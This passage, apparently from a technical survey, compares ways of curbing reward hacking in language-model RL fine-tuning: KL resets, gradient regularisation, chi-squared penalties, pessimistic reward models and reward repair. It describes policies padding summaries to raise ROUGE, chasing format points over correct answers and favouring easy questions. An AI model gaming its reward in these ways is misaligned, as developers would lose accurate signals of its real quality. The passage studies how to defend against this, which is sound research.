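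In theory, resets are only a way of loosening the penalty. If training reaches its optimum before each reset, the first round multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), up to normalisation. The second round starts from that result and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds,

π_k(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(k r(y)/β)

which is the optimum of a single run with weight β/k. In the earlier keyword-string example with β = 0.1, the best policy writes the string 45 per cent of the time after one round, 86 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three.

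Ackermann and colleagues found that practice differed from this theory. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward, and measured true quality with a larger reward model that had also labelled the training preferences. They reset the reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often the larger model preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one:

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
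|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models, by 8 to 16 points. For Pythia 1B, no fixed β did as well as resets. Ackermann and colleagues also compared a run at β = 0.06 with one that used resets at β = 0.3. By step 1,200, when the two should have had roughly the same optimum, they earned similar training reward, but the run with resets had clearly higher true quality. Lowering β in steps, to give each round the same optimum as a reset would, helped but did not close the gap.

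After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient became large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the policy's *sharpness*, which they measured by making 32 small random changes to the model's parameters and recording the largest drop in reward. The reward model also became more accurate on the policy's outputs during this phase. In their explanation, the next round therefore started from a policy whose outputs the reward model could score accurately, and the new penalty kept the policy near that starting point. Gradually lowering β doesn't keep the policy there, because the penalty still measures distance from the original model.

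This account also fits the finding that more steps between resets gave better quality for a given divergence. The evidence is still a correlation, though, and another learned model scored the "true quality". On a second dataset, of general instructions, resets did about as well as an ordinary penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested resets only with learned rewards.

Resets also remove the limit on total drift from the original model, a drawback that a short experiment may not reveal. If the policy has started to pad its summaries by the time of a reset, the new reference model pads too, and the penalty then discourages any move back to shorter ones.

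### Penalising steep gradients

If resets work by leading the policy to flatter regions, a developer could aim for flatness directly. Ackermann and colleagues did this with *gradient regularisation*, which replaces the KL penalty with one on the squared length of the reward's gradient:

maximise J − (γ/2) ‖∇J‖²

Here J is the expected reward, the gradient is taken with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the penalty's strength. It doesn't involve a reference model, so the policy can move any distance as long as the reward around it is not too steep.

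Differentiating the penalty exactly would need second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. A finite difference approximates them with a second ordinary gradient. Write the loss as −J. One step then goes as follows:

1. Sample answers, score them and compute the gradient of the loss, g₁.
2. Move the parameters by ε g₁, a tiny step that makes the loss slightly worse.
3. Compute the gradient there, g₂, on the same answers.
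4. Restore the parameters and update them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε in place of g₁.

In the maths runs, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to g₂, and the model learned from the gradient at a slightly worse version of itself. That gradient differs a lot from the original one near a sharp peak in the reward, but very little on a plateau.

Reusing the sampled answers introduces a small bias, because the shifted model would have written slightly different ones. Ackermann and colleagues tried correcting for the bias and found no consistent benefit. Computing the second gradient raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, still far less than the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

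#### Why flatness might mean accuracy

The argument has three steps. Penalising the gradient favours maxima where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward. Under some assumptions, the reward at such a maximum also changes little between similar outputs. If true quality also changes little between similar outputs, a large jump in the reward between them must be an error.

Suppose that true quality can differ by at most 0.5 between two similar summaries, but a reward model scores them 2 points apart. In the standard model of preferences, a difference d gives the better output a probability of σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) of winning a comparison. The reward model then predicts that the higher-scoring summary wins 88 per cent of the time, although the true figure is at most 62 per cent. Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the reward model's extra prediction loss:

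extra loss ≥ 2 [ σ(K) − σ(Lδ) ]² P

P is the probability that two of the policy's outputs are within a distance δ but differ in reward by more than K. L is an upper limit on how fast true quality changes with distance. With the numbers above, the bound is 0.13 P, so a policy that rarely writes such pairs avoids this source of error.

The proof assumes continuous outputs with Gaussian noise, but text is discrete. It also needs a measure of distance between texts, and Ackermann and colleagues suggest using the model's internal representations. They concede that true quality in maths may jump from zero to full marks at a single correct answer, which would break the assumption that quality changes gradually.

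The more serious limit is that although a steep reward implies errors, a flat one does not imply accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if a reward has flat but wrong maxima, their method could even cause reward hacking, and this could not be detected from the gradient. They did not see this in their experiments. In an extreme example from Moya and colleagues, a checker accepts every answer, so the gradient is zero.

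Padding may be a more ordinary example. Many different extra sentences can each match another word of the reference, so the gain in ROUGE recall probably doesn't depend much on the exact wording. But a good summary can lose a match when a synonym replaces one word, even though its quality stays the same. For word-overlap metrics, how sharply the score changes with wording may therefore not help much to identify gamed outputs.

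#### Format and easy questions in maths

With the program as checker, gradient regularisation reached 56.2 per cent accuracy on the GSM8K test for the 0.5B model and 75.7 per cent for the 1.5B model. The best alternative for both was using no penalty, which reached 52.1 and 72.9 per cent. The 0.5B model's results are averages over three runs with standard deviations of about 1 point or less, so its 4-point gain is probably real.

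The reward in this task gave up to 2 points for a correct answer. Four format checks together gave up to 3 points: one for an integer answer, two for the exact layout (with and without white space) and one for the right tags. A response could therefore earn most of the available reward without solving the problem. The 0.5B model trained without the penalty optimised mainly for format, scoring slightly higher on it than the regularised model but solving fewer problems.

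Ackermann and colleagues call this a kind of reward hacking, even though neither part of the reward is easy to hack on its own. It is mild, since a correct, well-formatted answer still earned the most, and accuracy without a penalty was far above its starting value of 3 per cent. The model seems to have learned the easy part of the reward at the expense of the hard part. Cutting the format points would be a simpler way to change that balance.

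Their second example uses harder problems (MATH) and groups the questions by how often the starting model got similar ones right. The table gives accuracy at steps 250 and 1,000:

| Starting accuracy | No penalty, step 250 | No penalty, step 1,000 | Gradient reg., step 250 | Gradient reg., step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 15.2 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| 20–40% | 39.0 | 37.6 | 39.8 | 41.8 |
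| 40–60% | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| 60–80% | 76.2 | 73.9 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| Over 80% | 87.0 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 89.2 |

Without a penalty, performance after step 250 improved only on the easiest group of questions. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the policy had hacked the reward by focusing on easy questions. But the largest fall, 2.3 points, was in the second-easiest group, which fits a general decline about as well as a shift from hard questions to easy ones. With gradient regularisation, performance improved on every group. Ackermann and colleagues did not train a model with a KL penalty on these problems, so we can't tell from this result which of the two penalties is better.

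#### How it compares with a KL penalty

Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all four GSM8K settings. With the judge, the smaller model reached 41.0 per cent, compared with 24.2 per cent under KL, and the larger model reached 67.8 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent. Neither penalty's weight was tuned for these runs, but the models trained with gradient regularisation used a higher learning rate, which may account for some of the difference.

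The comparison on general instructions is fairer, because there Ackermann and colleagues searched for a good strength for each method. The reward was a learned model, and GPT-4.1 Nano compared the answers with reference answers:

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
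| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty both times the whole procedure was repeated for the 1.5B model with a new random seed. Resets did slightly better than either method when the reward model was most accurate.

The advantage may not hold everywhere. In a side experiment on the Reddit summaries, the best setting of gradient regularisation reached 58.4 per cent with Pythia 1B, below the 62.2 per cent for a tuned KL penalty and the 78.1 per cent for resets in the main experiment. These were single runs and may have differed in length. The method is easy to apply to fixed text metrics such as ROUGE because it needs only the reward gradient, but Ackermann and colleagues came closest to testing such a metric in the format task.

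### Charging more for large ratios

Another option is to keep the reference model and measure the distance from it differently. The *chi-squared divergence* replaces the logarithm in KL with the probability ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[ π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ] − 1

A policy that always writes a one-in-10,000 output has a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 9,999.

In the two-output case, with a chi-squared penalty of weight β, the best share for an output with starting probability q₀ and extra reward Δ is

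q = q₀ + Δ q₀(1 − q₀)/(2β), up to a maximum of 1

Under a KL penalty, the odds of the output grow exponentially in Δ/β. Here its probability grows only in a straight line, and in proportion to q₀. The table compares the two for an output that turns a fail into a pass (Δ = 1), with β = 0.05:

| Share under the reference model | Best share, KL | Best share, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.8% | 0.001% |
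| 1% | 100% | 11% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

Equal values of β are not equally strict, because the weights multiply different quantities, but the pattern holds at any β. Chi-squared keeps rare outputs rare, which is useful if the output is an exploit but harmful if it is a correct solution the model has only just begun to find. It offers no special protection against exploits that are already common. Like KL, it gives two outputs with equal rewards the same relative odds they had under the reference model, so it can't separate a hack from a correct answer when both pass.

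A chi-squared penalty also limits exploits of extreme rewards that a KL penalty can miss. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence shrank towards zero as the exploits became rarer, but the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100. The gain in any quantity is at most the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and that quantity's variance under the reference model, so a small divergence guarantees a small error when the variance is finite. ROUGE is bounded and doesn't have this problem, so for text metrics the main advantage of chi-squared is how it treats rare exploits.

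There is little experimental support so far. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested χPO, a method by Huang and colleagues that builds chi-squared divergence into direct training on preference pairs. They used their own implementation because the original code was not available. On Reddit summaries, a judge preferred χPO's output to the human-written summary 39.2 per cent of the time, against 40.2 per cent for PPO with a KL penalty. On film reviews, χPO scored 92.8 for positive sentiment and PPO scored 91.8. Neither difference is large enough to favour one divergence over the other. Outside text, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, credit Laidlaw and colleagues with showing that a different choice of divergence can improve policies in sequential decision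 tasks.

A chi-squared penalty needs only the probabilities from the policy and the reference model, so a developer could use it with any rule-based reward, but it is harder to estimate for long texts. If every token of a 53-token summary is 30 per cent more probable under the policy than under the reference model, the log-ratio for the whole summary is 13.9, but the ratio is about 1.1 million. A few such samples would dominate the estimate for a batch.

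### Lowering the reward where it is unreliable

All these penalties leave the reward's mistakes in place. Xu and colleagues instead change the reward model so that it gives low scores where the training data offer little support for high ones. They call the method PET. It begins with an ordinary reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and repeats three steps:

1. For each prompt, sample 64 answers from a likelihood-trained model and pick the one that the reward model scores highest.
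2. Adjust the reward model to reduce that answer's lead over a typical answer.
3. In the same update, keep the reward model's predictions consistent with the human choices.

Step 2 lowers the scores of the answers the reward currently favours. Step 3 prevents this for types of answer that people have been shown to prefer. The result is a *pessimistic* reward, roughly the lowest estimate of quality that still fits the data.

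Xu and colleagues then trained Pythia 1B with PPO on Reddit summaries. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared the results with human-written summaries:

| Reward | KL penalty | Preferred to human summary | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the KL penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward but improved the one trained on the pessimistic reward. Without the penalty, the pessimistic-reward policy moved more than ten times as far from the reference model as the ordinary-reward policy did with it, yet its summaries were about as good. Divergence itself did no harm here once the reward stopped favouring bad outputs. The gain was larger on film reviews, where the sentiment score rose from 91.8 with the ordinary reward and KL penalty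 to 98.3.

PET's theory guarantees a policy about as good as any best-of-n policy that the preference data cover well, provided the reward model could represent the true reward. Neither the method nor the guarantee applies to plain ROUGE, which has no parameters to adjust and no preference data to fit. Developers can still be pessimistic by hand, subtracting points where they know a rule is unreliable. Examples include DAPO's length penalty and *Tülu 3*'s deduction for answers that don't end properly.

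### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a reward that a person wrote as a rule, which makes their method the closest fit to a text metric. One of their examples is a traffic system with average speed as its reward, where cars can raise the average by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway. Designers usually discover such behaviour after training, edit the rule and train again. *Preference-Based Reward Repair* automates that cycle by learning a correction g and adding it to the original reward:

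repaired reward = original reward + g

In each round, the policy trains on the current reward. People then compare its behaviour with a safe reference policy's, and their choices update the correction g. The loss for g has three parts. The first fits g to the human choices. The second keeps g near zero for pairs that the original rule already ranked correctly, so that the correction doesn't disturb those rankings. The third applies to pairs that the rule ranked wrongly. It keeps g near zero on the preferred behaviour, which encourages g to lower the score of the worse one.

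That last choice reflects an assumption that hand-written rewards mostly fail by being too high. Paulus and colleagues' summaries of the racing article fit this assumption well, since the fragmented summary outscored the readable one by 0.06 in ROUGE-1. If a reader prefers the readable summary, the correction has to lower the fragmented one's score by more than 0.06, and ideally it would learn to do the same for other summaries that end in fragments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weaken the two restraining parts of the loss over time, in case the assumption is wrong.

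On benchmarks for reward hacking, the method matched or beat learning a reward from scratch and other ways of repairing the rule, while using substantially fewer human comparisons. The benchmarks are sequential decision tasks without text. A variant of the method provably learns as efficiently as an earlier method, up to constant factors, in small, discrete environments where true quality is a weighted sum of known features.

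To repair ROUGE this way, a developer would need a model that predicts g from a summary, and people to compare summaries in every round. Because the corrected reward is partly learned, the policy may find new ways to exploit it, which the later rounds of comparisons are meant to catch. A KL penalty takes much less work, but unlike the human comparisons, it provides no evidence about which high-scoring outputs are gamed.
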